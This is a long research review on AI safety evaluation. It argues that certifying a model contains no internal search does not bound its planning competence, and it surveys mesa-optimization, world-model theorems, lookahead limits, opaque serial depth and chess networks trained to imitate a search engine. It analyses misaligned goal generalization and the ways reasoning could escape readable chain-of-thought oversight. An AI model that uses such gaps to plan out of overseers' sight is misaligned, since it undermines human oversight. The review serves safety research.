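# Limiting what plans an AI system can find, instead of certifying that it contains no search

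## What a limit on planning competence is, and why "no search inside" is not enough

A competence limit is an assurance that an AI system's success rate on a given class of goals, with given resources, stays below a stated level. For example, a developer might claim that a model left alone with a computer for a day will break into a well-defended network less than once in a thousand tries. A mechanism certificate is instead an assurance about what the system contains. A much-discussed version is "no internal search", which means that nothing inside the network generates plans and compares them.

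Certifying that an AI system contains no search and limiting the plans it can find both respond to the worry that it might devise effective plans for goals nobody intended, some of which may run against the interests of the people using it. Nobody writes a neural network's behaviour line by line. Engineers choose a score, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's numerical parameters, often billions of them, until the network scores well. The engineers then have a system that works, but they don't know in much detail how. An inspector can look for the mechanism that would produce unintended plans, or try to limit what the system can achieve by any mechanism. Looking for the mechanism may not be enough, because a large enough collection of learned rules of thumb might produce the same actions as a planner without containing one.

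### Search and the learned optimizer

*Recent Advances in AI Planning* (Weld, 1999) gives the classical definition of a planner in terms of only its inputs and outputs. The planner receives descriptions of the initial state, the goal and the available actions, and returns a sequence of actions that will achieve the goal from any state that fits the description of the initial state. One way to produce such a sequence is search, which means generating several candidate plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting among them, as a chess program does when it examines thousands of lines of play before moving.

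*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. If training produces a network that does this, the paper calls the network a mesa-optimizer. Under this definition, good performance does not show that a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap holds water in very reliably, but its designer did all the searching. Similarly, a model that stores the right output for each input separately cannot be a mesa-optimizer, however well it performs.

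Hubinger and colleagues feared that the network's own objective could differ from the one engineers used in training. For example, an agent might learn to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and scattered red objects, it may then navigate skilfully to the red objects instead of the doors. They assumed that search is what makes behaviour coherent enough for this to be dangerous, but added in a footnote that it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for such coherence.

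### Direct and amortized optimization

A distinction from Bayesian statistics helps describe what a system without search might do instead. Let x be a situation, y a possible response, and f(y; x) a measure of how bad that response is in that situation. Direct optimization computes the y that minimizes f(y; x) afresh for each x. Given more time, such a program can keep improving its answer.

Amortized optimization does the work of finding good responses in advance. Developers collect many situations with good responses to them, and training fits a function ŷ(x; θ), with parameters θ, that maps a situation to an estimate of the best response. (In reinforcement learning, there are no good responses to start from, so training uses rewards.) *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022) calls a model "fully amortized" when it does this mapping without any access to the objective f. Solving the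 training examples takes a lot of computation but happens only once, and each later answer takes a single pass through the network. The term "amortized" comes from accounting and refers to spreading that initial computation over the later answers.

For example, an operator can sample a hundred answers from a language model, score each with another model and keep the best, which is search at the moment of use. The operator can also train the model on the winning answers until it produces something close to them on the first attempt. The running system then no longer does this search but keeps much of its benefit.

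An amortized policy is a learned mapping from situations straight to good actions, with the work of finding those actions done during training. A heuristic bundle is a policy made of many learned rules of limited scope that together act competently, with no general search procedure. "Amortized" describes when the work was done, while "bundle" describes the policy's internal structure. Many systems combine learned policies with search. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, runs an explicit tree search, but trained networks propose the moves and judge the positions. A language model with no search in any single pass may still write out several candidate plans in its reasoning and compare them. This is search spread over many passes, so a certificate that covered only one pass would miss it.

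### A planner turned into a table

In a four-by-four grid maze without loops, only one direct route joins any two cells. A planner that has the map can find this route by breadth-first search. It lists the cells one step from the start, then those two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal, and then traces the route back. There are 16 × 15 = 240 ordered pairs of different start and goal cells. Running the planner on every pair and recording the first move of each answer (north, south, east or west) gives a table of 240 rows. Each move takes two bits, so the moves fit into 480 bits.

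If the planner is now removed, the agent can still act by looking up its current cell and goal in the table at each step and making the move listed there. It follows exactly the routes the planner would have chosen, but an inspector would find no candidate plans and no predicted outcomes inside it. (Finding a row is "search" in the database sense, but it doesn't involve comparing plans.) A certificate of "no search inside" would be true, but within this maze it would not rule out anything the planner could do.

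The table also contains enough information to redraw the maze, because for any two neighbouring cells, the stored move goes directly from one to the other exactly when no wall separates them. It therefore contains a world model, meaning information sufficient to predict the next state from the current state and action. Theorems about competent agents extend this point well beyond mazes.

The table and the planner behave differently when something changes. Suppose we close a passage in the middle of the maze, with eight cells on either side, and open another so that every cell stays reachable. The old route ran through the closed passage for 128 of the 240 pairs, and for those the table now keeps sending the agent into a wall. The planner, given the new map, finds new routes. The table also fails if the walls stay the same but the goal becomes to collect tokens from three cells in whatever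 order is quickest. The planner can compare the six orders. The table has no row for such a request, and any code that used its rows to measure and compare the six tours would itself be a search.

### The objection from size

An obvious objection is that tables are unworkable outside toy problems. A four-by-four grid has 24 places where a wall might stand, so there are about 17 million possible layouts, and a table covering them all would need about 4 billion rows. An eight-by-eight grid has more than 10^33 layouts.

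Planning researchers argued about this in a single issue of *AI Magazine* in 1989. They disagreed over "universal plans", functions that assign an immediately executable action to every possible situation. In *Universal Planning*, Ginsberg argued against the idea by counting. With *n* on-off sensors, there are 2^*n* situations. If the agent has *a* actions and can take any combination of them, there are (2^*a*)^(2^*n*) different universal plans. There are at most 16^*g* × (*g* + *n*)^(2*g* + *a*) different circuits with *g* logic gates. For there to be as many circuits as plans, *g* has to grow on the order of 2^*n*, which is about a quadrillion gates for fifty sensors.

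Thirty years later, Hubinger and colleagues made a similar argument for expecting trained networks to search. Suppose training can supply P bits of optimization, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates, and the environment comes in N versions, each needing its own policy. Building in a search procedure worth x bits per version uses f(x) bits of training. The rest is divided among the versions, so each receives (P − f(x))/N + x bits. In an invented example, training supplies 1,000 bits, and a search procedure uses 600 of them and contributes 20 bits per version. With 10 versions, each gets 100 bits from pure rule-learning and 60 with search. With 100 versions, each gets 10 bits from rule-learning and 24 with search. The two approaches are equal at 30 versions. If this model were right, a system without search would be weak in any sufficiently varied environment, so certifying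 that it contains no search would also establish a limit on its competence.

Both arguments assume that different situations have nothing in common. *Penguins Can Make Cake* (Chapman, 1989) challenges that assumption. Ginsberg had offered the problem of stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which has more than 9! possible situations. Chapman built a program, Blockhead, that copies any stack of blocks it is shown. It has a circuit of 152 gates and a simple visual system that moves a few markers around the scene. One marker finds the bottom of the stack to copy. Another finds a block with the same letter, and if other blocks lie on top of that one, the program moves them to the table. It then puts the block on the copy, moves the first marker up by one, and repeats the routine. Chapman ran it with 45 blocks, which allow about 10^56 arrangements, and reported that it acts correctly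 in every one. Blockhead has no planner and no model of the whole scene, and it can clear the blocks on top of the one it needs without identifying them.

Chapman called Blockhead a toy. Its visual system reads the block positions from the program's own data instead of from pixels, and a person wrote its rules instead of training producing them. Still, it shows that a system doesn't have to search just because it handles too many situations to store. Chapman had worked out what to do beforehand, in the day it took to write the program. *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) similarly described universal plans as stored reactions to whole classes of situation, which save time but use more space.

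The concessions on each side matter most to a safety assessor. Ginsberg did not deny that an agent could carry ready-made responses to all reasonably likely contingencies, but argued that, unless it can replan, its abilities stay limited by decisions its designers made when they built the table. Chapman granted that Pengi, an earlier and more serious system of the same type, was specific to one domain and could not recognize certain novel situations. So a system that can't replan has a limit, but where that limit falls depends on how much structure the tasks share, which "no search inside" does not specify.

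A system that contains no search can still solve a very wide range of planning problems. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, an essay on whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like internals, points out that the rule "stay against the left wall" solves every maze that has no loops. The rule needs no map or memory of the route, and it works on new mazes of any size.

There are also reasons to expect training to find such rules. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that ordinary training fixes the amount of computation and looks for the best result within it. A network that uses steps to compare candidates has fewer left for running a better policy, so the outcome may be "a diffuse bundle of heuristics". The essay allows for exceptions in domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes. It is a reply to Hubinger and colleagues,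 who thought that a preference for short programs would favour search, since one general procedure is shorter than a long list of answers. Researchers would need to look inside trained networks to learn which pressure is stronger in practice.

### Nobody agrees on what counts as search

Certifying that a system contains no search also requires a test for search. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* uses "search" to mean evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best, and treats it as a matter of degree. In the discussion beneath the essay, the alignment researcher John Wentworth rejects this definition. He says search is any process that takes a goal from a broad class and returns a plan that achieves it, and that listing and checking candidates is merely a crude way to do so. Gauss–Jordan elimination, which solves systems of linear equations without trying candidate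 answers, is search only under Wentworth's definition. His definition is close to a statement about competence, because certifying that a system contains no search in that sense would require showing that it can't meet a broad range of goals.

*Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski's essay responding to the 2019 paper, locates the difficulty in the idea of an optimizer. It distinguishes "selection", an internal process of trying options and keeping the good ones, from "control", which describes only how effectively a system steers events. A guided missile may track its target with a simple world model and explicit formulae and never compare two plans. Demski objected that the 2019 definition leaves out powerful controllers like this, and plants too. *Searching for Search*, which set out to study search in neural networks, concedes that "we don't even know what 'search' is".

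Testing from outside won't settle the matter either. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* explains that a table can imitate any function on any finite set of test questions, so one can exclude a table only by knowing the program's size. A table with k distinct inputs and k distinct outputs takes at least 2k × log₂(2k) bits even under perfect compression, or about 22,000 bits for a thousand questions. If a program shorter than that answers all thousand correctly, it is not a table. By the same formula, excluding a table for a network whose parameters fill a trillion bits would take some 14 billion test questions. Even then, the network could still be any kind of heuristic bundle other than a pure table. *Robust finite policies are nontrivially structured* gets a little further for very simple machines, proving that those meeting certain robustness criteria must share a structural feature. Knowing the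 mechanism would still be useful, mainly for predicting behaviour where nobody has tested.

### The full form of a competence limit

Written out, the alternative claim has six parts:

*For every goal in class G and every environment in set E, the system, using at most resources B, succeeds at tasks of horizon n or longer at a rate below p; and the evaluators hold this with confidence c.*

It looks fussy, but the claim collapses if any part is missing.

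No system would satisfy the limit if it didn't specify a class of goals, G, because every system achieves some goal. Hubinger and colleagues note that even a bottle cap perfectly achieves the goal of behaving like a bottle cap. The limit must also hold for every goal in G, not just on average, because a system that always achieves one goal out of a thousand can still have a low average.

The environments matter because the maze table is perfect in its own maze but can fail on more than half the pairs after one change to the walls. An evaluator who tested only the changed maze would report that the agent is weak, which is false in the original maze.

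Resources B cover the number of attempts, the tools and the length of reasoning the system may use. In a four-by-four maze without loops, the left-wall rule reaches any goal within 30 moves but often needs more than 10. The number of attempts matters even more. A system that succeeds 5% of the time has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent tries, and one success is enough for an attacker who loses little by failing. B should also include how much elicitation the limit allows for, meaning the effort put into bringing out the system's best performance through prompting, tools or further training. When testers put in little of this effort, a low score mostly reflects the test rather than the system's ability.

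Without n, the number of steps, the claim has to cover one-step tasks, at which nearly every system succeeds. Without p, the limit on the success rate, "cannot" may mean anything from "never" to "not usually", and even a 1% success rate would produce about a hundred successes in ten thousand attempts. The confidence level, c, is needed because a few trials leave the true success rate uncertain. If a system fails all of twenty independent trials, the results are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of almost 14%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 trials without a success, and the bound covers only tasks like the ones in the trials.

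*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* has to specify a similar list to ask precisely whether good performance implies that a program contains an agent: the class of environments, the running time, the performance level and the length of the program. Precise claims about competence and about internal structure both require such details, but an evaluator can determine most of those for a competence limit by running tests.

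### Horizon, novelty and unseen goals

Horizon is the most natural thing to limit, because errors compound. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a hundred steps in a row only 37% of the time. Goal depth measures horizon as the number of sub-goals the system must achieve in order. Time horizon measures it as the task length, in human expert working time, at which a statistical fit predicts the system will succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. Neither measure marks a length beyond which the system always fails. The 50% point is a poor guide to how often a system completes much longer tasks, and errors don't compound if the individual steps don't fail. The maze table, for example, is as reliable over its longest route as over its shortest.

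Novelty is how far a plan lies from a stated reference set, such as the training data or what people already know. Amortized policies offer some hope of limiting novelty because they extend solutions from training, so they should get worse further from it. A direct optimizer with enough computing time, by contrast, can find plans unlike any before. But it is hard to choose a measure of distance, because a route through a new maze is new as a whole but made entirely of familiar turns. Novelty also depends on the reference set, since a plan that specialists already know may be new to the person asking for it.

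An unseen goal is a goal, or a whole problem domain, that the system was not trained on. An unseen goal doesn't require a novel plan, since an old trick may achieve a new goal. A plan can also be novel when the goal is familiar, as when a player wins an ordinary game of chess in a way nobody has tried. The three-token errand in the maze is an unseen goal for the table. It is much harder to show that any goal is unseen for a model trained on a large part of the internet.

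### Measurement and danger

Developers want competence limits mainly as premises for an inability argument, a safety argument that a system is not capable enough to cause a stated harm. The evidence must show that people can measure the limit well enough to justify the values given for p and c, and that causing the harm would require success beyond the limit.

*Malign generalization without internal search* describes a simulated lunar lander trained where every landing pad is red. It learns to fire its thrusters according to where the red ground lies. The controller is a short list of if-then rules. Given a red crater and a blue pad, it steers competently into the crater, which is the same failure as in the red-door example but without any search. Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, replied that capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk probably do need optimization inside,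 though he was "pretty uncertain" about it. The essay's answer is that the same outer list of rules could call far more powerful subroutines, some of which might search, and the failure could still come from the list. A cap on horizon or novelty would not have stopped the lander, because its flight was short and used only skills it had practised.

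## Formal results linking competence to what a system knows

The lunar lander needed very little information about the world to steer itself into a crater, but goals with many steps require more. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent able to achieve long sequences of sub-goals must have an accurate model of its environment encoded in its behaviour, whatever mechanism produces that behaviour. An evaluator might therefore hope to establish a limit on a system's competence by showing that it lacks the necessary information. The theorem includes an explicit error bound, which can be used to work out how strong a limit it provides.

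### The environment, the goals and the agent

The environment in the theorem has a finite set of states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P that can depend on s, a and s′. The agent can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions, and it always sees which state it is in. The maze from the previous section is such an environment, with every P equal to 0 or 1.

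The simplest goal is to reach one of a chosen set of states now, at the next step or eventually. A goal may also require a particular action. Sub-goals can be arranged in a fixed order, and their number is the goal depth. Joining several such sequences with "or" makes a composite goal, whose depth is that of its deepest alternative. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine, which takes a series of actions that must all succeed, or find an engineer and report the fault. A competent robot has to judge which alternative is more likely to succeed.

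An agent is a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. It has failure rate δ up to depth n if, for every composite goal no deeper than n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest chance any policy could achieve. This definition covers planners, lookup tables and bundles of heuristics, because it puts no condition on how the agent works or was trained. But δ is a relative measure. If the best possible policy achieves some goal 2% of the time, so does an agent with δ = 0. A competence limit caps the absolute success rate, so an evaluator can't derive one from δ alone.

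### Reading a probability off a policy

Suppose an investigator wants to know P, the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and can only ask the agent what it would do. The investigator gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. Both require it to go to s, take action a, see where it lands, and return to s, until it has done this N times. The first alternative starts with action a and succeeds if the agent lands in s′ at most k times. The second starts with a different action, b, and succeeds if the agent lands in s′ more than k times. The agent can't influence where it lands, so the best it can do is choose the alternative more likely to succeed, and its first action shows which one it chose.

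The investigator repeats the question with increasing values of k. Suppose P = 0.3 and there are ten trials. With k = 2, "more than two" has a 62% chance and "at most two" has a 38% chance, so an optimal agent starts with b. With k = 3, "at most three" has a 65% chance, so the agent switches to a. The switching point, k*, is the median number of successes, and k*/N = 0.3 estimates P. Each trial uses two sub-goals (take a in s, then land as specified) and the opening action adds one more, so N trials make a goal of depth 2N + 1.

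An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but not by much. Failure rate δ allows it to choose an alternative only if that alternative's chance is at least (1 − δ) times the other's. It follows that the number of successes is at or below k* with probability at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), and the same holds for "at or above". By Chebyshev's one-sided inequality, the probability of landing t or more standard deviations out on one side of the mean is at most 1/(1 + t²). Putting these together gives t² ≤ 1/(1 − δ). Since the standard deviation of the count is √(NP(1 − P)), dividing by N and substituting N = (n − 1)/2 gives Theorem 1, where P̂ is the estimate:

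|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0, the error is at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1. This is a worst-case guarantee. An optimal agent would switch at 12 or 13 of the 25 trials, which puts the estimate within 0.02. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate (δ = 0.5), the bound rises to 0.14. For an agent with δ = 0.9, the bound is 0.1 at depth n = 501. So an agent that fails most of the time, but keeps up the same modest success rate over hundreds of sub-goals, must still have an accurate model of the world encoded in its policy.

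Rare events are the exception. At P = 0.01 and depth 51, the error bound for an optimal agent is 0.02, twice the probability, and the procedure would estimate the probability as zero. So a system can be fully competent up to that depth while acting as though a one-in-a-hundred event never happens.

At depth 1 the formula divides by zero and gives no information. Theorem 2 shows that no procedure could narrow down P from the policy alone for every optimal "myopic" agent, meaning one whose goals all have to come true immediately after its first action. If every action in an environment has the same effect, every choice is optimal, so whatever policy the agent has is consistent with P being anything from 0 to 1. An optimal myopic agent therefore doesn't need a world model, and its policy need not reveal one.

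### An experiment with twenty states

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. Each agent learned a model from 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration and then planned with it. They trained ten agents for each amount of experience, and the extraction procedure used only the agents' choices. With questions of depth 50, the mean error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. Across agents, the error fell roughly as n^(−1/2), where n is the greatest depth at which an agent kept its average failure rate to 4%.

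Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The procedure still worked because their average failure rate was low, which is encouraging for using it on real systems. Asking the same agent deeper questions soon stopped reducing the error. For the most experienced agents, the error was 0.066 at depth 10, 0.032 at depth 100 and 0.031 at depth 600, presumably because the remaining error came from the agents' own mistakes about the world.

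These agents were designed to plan with an explicit model. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model from behaviour, but it doesn't show a network learning a model without being explicitly trained to. The support for that claim is the theorem itself.

### Running the theorem backwards

Safety assessors would want to use the result in reverse, inferring a lack of competence from a lack of knowledge. Take P = 0.5 again. For an optimal agent the bound is 0.204 at depth 13 and 0.189 at depth 15, the next depth that the construction uses. So if the procedure, run with seven trials, returns an estimate that is off by 0.2 or more, the agent cannot be fully competent at all goals beyond depth 13. (The evaluator has to know the true P to measure the error, which is easy in a simulated environment and hard in an office network.)

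Estimates from seven trials are multiples of 1/7, and the nearest one that is far enough off is 2/7, an error of 0.21. To produce it, such an agent must have bet on "at most two out of seven", which has a 23% chance, when "more than two" had a 77% chance. That is a real failure, with δ at least 0.7 on this goal, but it shows only that the agent bets badly on one event that behaves like a coin toss. The agent could still be perfect at every other goal, including the one that worries people.

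The gap is logical, so a better bound will not close it. A single failure makes "competent at every goal in the class" false, whereas a competence limit needs the much stronger claim that the system stays below the stated rate on every goal in the class. Partial competence widens the gap. With P = 0.5, an error of 0.2 rules out only combinations of n and δ where (n − 1)(1 − δ) exceeds 12.5. An agent that achieves a tenth of the best possible success rate on every goal down to depth 125 is not ruled out, because the product is only 12.4, and that level of success may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

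To show that a system's ignorance usefully limits what it can do, someone would also have to show that the dangerous goal depends on the missing information and that no other route to the goal avoids the need for it. Developers who withhold hazardous knowledge from a model during training hope that both conditions hold.

Knowledge doesn't imply competence either. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy contains a world model, but they say explicitly that they don't prove the agent uses it to plan. The maze table encodes where all the walls are, yet it can't compute the quickest way to collect three tokens. Richens and colleagues also point out that an agent could have a good model and plan badly with it. Their procedure, which uses only behaviour, would then underestimate what the agent knows, and looking inside the network might do better. Such hidden knowledge is a concern for developers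 because a better planner attached to the same network could use it.

Combining this result with an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt shows that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. An agent can be optimal for every goal in one environment even if that environment's transition probabilities don't determine which of two linked variables causes the other, but it needs to know the causal direction once someone intervenes on one of them.

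### Randomness and hidden states

The original theorem assumes that the agent never randomizes and always sees the full state, and neither is true of a language model working on a computer. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions. For an agent that randomizes, the investigator looks at which opening action is more probable. The proof now requires δ below one half, because an agent that is allowed to do half as well as the best could toss a fair coin at every question and reveal nothing. With N trials, the error is at most

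√( 2P(1 − P)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) ).

For P = 0.5, δ = 0 and 25 trials, this is about 0.18, compared with 0.1 for an agent that doesn't randomize. Randomizing makes the recovered model less precise, but a competent agent must still have one.

The same bound holds when the agent sees only partial or noisy observations of the state. Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive, since it holds even in a world where every state looks identical, but explains that it is less impressive than it sounds. After the opening bet, the agent can do no better than move at random until it happens to visit s and take action a often enough, which always happens eventually because there is no time limit. The agent only has to reason about its first choice, when it works out which count is more likely. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false,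 and that it also fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes instead of the true states.

I would be wrong to treat this as a technicality, because it affects what a failure on these questions means.

A wrong bet shows that the agent has one probability wrong. It provides almost no evidence of how well the agent can act in the world to reach a goal, because the questions never require it to do so.

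Cifuentes also shortens the questions. A 25-trial either-or goal covers 2^25 (more than 33 million) sequences of outcomes, which nobody would put to a real system. The new version compares two sequences: landing in s′ on r visits in a row, which has probability P^r, or missing it on m visits in a row, which has probability (1 − P)^m. If the agent doesn't randomize, an evaluator can estimate P by varying r and m, with an error that shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than before. An evaluator could ask a real system these questions, and the theorem now applies to agents with a much narrower range of abilities.

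### Why search depth does not bound competence

Another approach, limiting how far ahead a system looks, doesn't necessarily limit the length of the plans it can carry out. A planner that simulates only three steps into the future can still carry out a plan of thirty, because it can store the value of what lies beyond the third step.

Let V(s) be the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal from state s. Suppose an agent knows V for every state and looks one step ahead, choosing the action that minimizes the immediate cost plus the expected V of the next state. The minimum of that sum is V(s), because an optimal plan consists of a first action followed by an optimal plan from whatever state comes next. Every action the agent chooses is therefore optimal, and so is its whole route, however long, which means that one step of lookahead with a perfect value function performs as well as unlimited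 search.

In the four-by-four maze, we could replace the table of moves with a table of distances to the goal. The agent checks the neighbouring cells it can enter and moves to the one with the smallest distance. It never simulates more than one move, yet it finds the shortest route to goals as many as 15 moves away. The distances needn't be exact. In a maze without loops, the right neighbour is one move closer to the goal than the current cell and all the others are one move further, so the agent still chooses correctly if every estimate is off by less than one move.

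Perfect value functions don't exist for most real problems, and an estimate trained for one set of goals may be useless for another. Lookahead can make up for some of those errors. How long a plan the agent can carry out therefore depends on both its lookahead and its stored value estimates, and an inspector who measures only the lookahead has measured the part that training can most easily replace.

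### Planning through a chain of tools

*Capability-Gated Planning* (Hassoon and Dredze, 2026) directly compares the two kinds of planner in automated science. A planner has to answer a question about a hidden system, and it can either run weak measurements that take few resources or build tools. Each tool requires the one before it, and only the last makes a decisive measurement possible. Building a tool reveals nothing about the answer, just as building a microscope reveals nothing about cells.

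A planner might score each action by the information it will yield within d steps. If the decisive measurement is more than d steps away, building the first tool scores the same as an action that uses resources and yields no information. Any weak measurement scores higher, so the planner never starts the chain of steps that leads to the decisive one. Hassoon and Dredze prove that for every fixed d, there are problems on which such a planner uses more resources than the best plan by an arbitrarily large factor.

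In their simulations, the hidden system was a circuit of logic gates, and the chains were one to four tools long. A planner that looked H steps ahead succeeded only if the chain had fewer than H tools, since the final measurement also takes a step. With four steps of lookahead, it solved chains of one, two and three tools but failed on four. Their own planner, CG-Plan, solved all four lengths. It looks one step ahead and adds a cost-to-goal term, which combines the cost of the required tools it hasn't built yet with an estimate of the measurements still to come. In a separate test with two-tool chains, CG-Plan succeeded in all 20 simulated worlds, but failed in all 20 when the cost-to-goal term was set to zero.

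The difference in computation was just as large. With 11 actions to choose from, exhaustive search examined 135 possibilities per decision at two steps of lookahead and 18,661 at four, while CG-Plan evaluated about 11 candidates at any chain length. Random sampling of possible futures could also find the route, but it took 300 simulations per decision on the standard problem and 1,000 on a harder one.

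The authors wrote the cost-to-goal term by hand, and it relies on a complete list of which tool requires which. They designed the problems to expose short-sighted planners, and say they don't know how often real research resembles these problems. The results therefore show how little search a system needs once it has such a term, but not that a trained network would acquire one.

Short lookahead also did not limit success when the environment offered a shortcut. Hassoon and Dredze varied how much the cheap measurements leaked about the hidden circuit. A planner that looked one step ahead for information succeeded in 12% of worlds at a leakage of 0.03, 84% at 0.06 and all of them at 0.08, without building any tools. At a leakage of 0.02, a short-sighted planner also succeeded in every world when it made one in ten choices at random and had ten times the usual budget. Its cost was 11 to 19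 times that of CG-Plan.

A developer could still try to use limited lookahead as a safeguard, but they would have to show that the system judges actions only by what happens within H steps and has no learned estimate of what happens after that. This is a claim about what the network contains, so the developer would again need a mechanism certificate.

### Opaque serial depth

The last formal limit is on how much a model can compute without writing anything down. A language model based on the standard transformer design produces text in small units called tokens, and each token takes one pass through a fixed stack of layers. The model can carry a result from the top of the stack back to the bottom only by writing a token and reading it again. A long enough chain of steps that each depend on the one before therefore has to go through the model's written reasoning, where people can inspect it.

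Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure this in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break the network into simple operations with at most two inputs each and count the operations on the longest path, restarting the count at every step that people can read. Parallel operations don't add to the length, so summing eight numbers has depth three: four additions, then two, then one. Since different circuits can compute the same function, the definition uses the shallowest one of reasonable size. Finding that circuit is usually intractable, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds at full input length range from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest.

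Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for an ordinary transformer with L layers, internal width d and input length S:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

A model with 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and room for 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 8,600. Doubling the input length adds only 100. Sheffield and colleagues found no depth above 17,000 among models with published weights that reason in text. They report that OpenAI's chief scientist said the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

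Changing the architecture can greatly raise the figure. If the model feeds its internal state back into itself instead of writing tokens, the depth of one pass is multiplied by the number of hidden steps, so a thousand steps would raise the example above to 8.6 million. If it keeps a memory that people can't read and updates it from one task to the next, the architecture sets no upper limit on depth. A developer can work this out before training begins, which few safety measures allow.

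A model's opaque serial depth depends heavily on what counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that drafts a block of text and revises it over up to 48 rounds. If people can read the intermediate drafts, the model's opaque serial depth is about 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model. If they can't, it is roughly 48 times as large in the worst case, though the model usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds. Sheffield and colleagues propose a rule for such cases. A step counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material people understand, if nobody has since added new kinds of output, and if nobody has retrained the model to use the tokens as a code for another kind of data. Under this rule, text still counts as readable even if later training has turned it into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accept that flaw because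 developers can calculate the resulting measure in advance.

A low value limits how much new planning a system can do between readable steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits of reasonable size cannot solve the general problem of planning in environments like those in the world-model theorem. But the result concerns how difficulty grows with problem size, and several thousand sequential operations are ample for small problems. For example, breadth-first search of the four-by-four maze needs at most 15 rounds, each only a few operations deep.

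A low opaque serial depth doesn't cap the length of the plans a system can find. The count of serial steps restarts with every readable token, so a model that reasons over a million words has the same opaque serial depth as one that answers immediately. The model that reasons at length may produce a plan as long and dangerous as any other, and the safeguard is that somebody can read the plan.

Measuring circuit depth also misses stored plans. Any function has a shallow circuit if the circuit can be a huge table of answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such tables only by limiting the circuit's size, and the 240-row maze table is far too small to be excluded. Large models can also store more without getting deeper. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' calculator gave a depth of 4,096 for a 91-billion-parameter design that uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, compared with 11,268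 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, although the larger design had a much shorter input.

Training can move work from the written reasoning into the stored part. Sheffield and colleagues discuss methods that teach a model to do several reasoning steps within a single pass. They don't count this as an increase in depth, because the layers are the same as before. The model then reaches the same answer with less written reasoning, and evaluators would notice only by testing how well it performs with none.

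## Game-playing networks trained without a search procedure

A network can learn to play strong chess without an attached search program by imitating a program that searches. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, using the chess engine Stockfish 16 as the teacher. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move in about 530 million positions. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken about 24 years to compute one after another.

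They then trained transformers to reproduce the estimates. The largest has 270 million parameters in 16 layers. Given a position and a move, it predicts the chance of winning. To play, a short program runs the model on every legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance.

The network reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, where every move of the solution had to be right. It can't have memorized most of the answers, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data.

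The network was still clearly weaker than its teacher, Stockfish, which solved 99.8% of the puzzles with the same 50 milliseconds per move. In a tournament between programs, Stockfish was rated 2711 and the network 2299. Under the standard rating formula, a player that far behind is expected to score about 9% of the points. The network's Lichess rating was about 600 points lower against other programs than against people. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games that programs would keep playing, that programs punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that the two sets of ratings may not be comparable.

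The network had particular trouble finishing games it was winning. The training data gave every forced win a value of 100%, so mate in three scored the same as mate in five. The network's input doesn't include its earlier moves, so it could switch between winning plans without completing any of them. To address this on Lichess, the researchers consulted Stockfish whenever the five best moves all scored above 99%. The system that earned the rating therefore used some search in positions it had practically won.

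Comparing the predictions for each legal move is arguably a search one move deep. The researchers also trained a version that predicts the best move directly. With 9 million parameters, it solved 65.7% of puzzles, while a network of the same size that scores each move solved 83.3%. Further tests suggested that it did worse largely because it had fewer training examples.

### Unusual positions and unfamiliar rules

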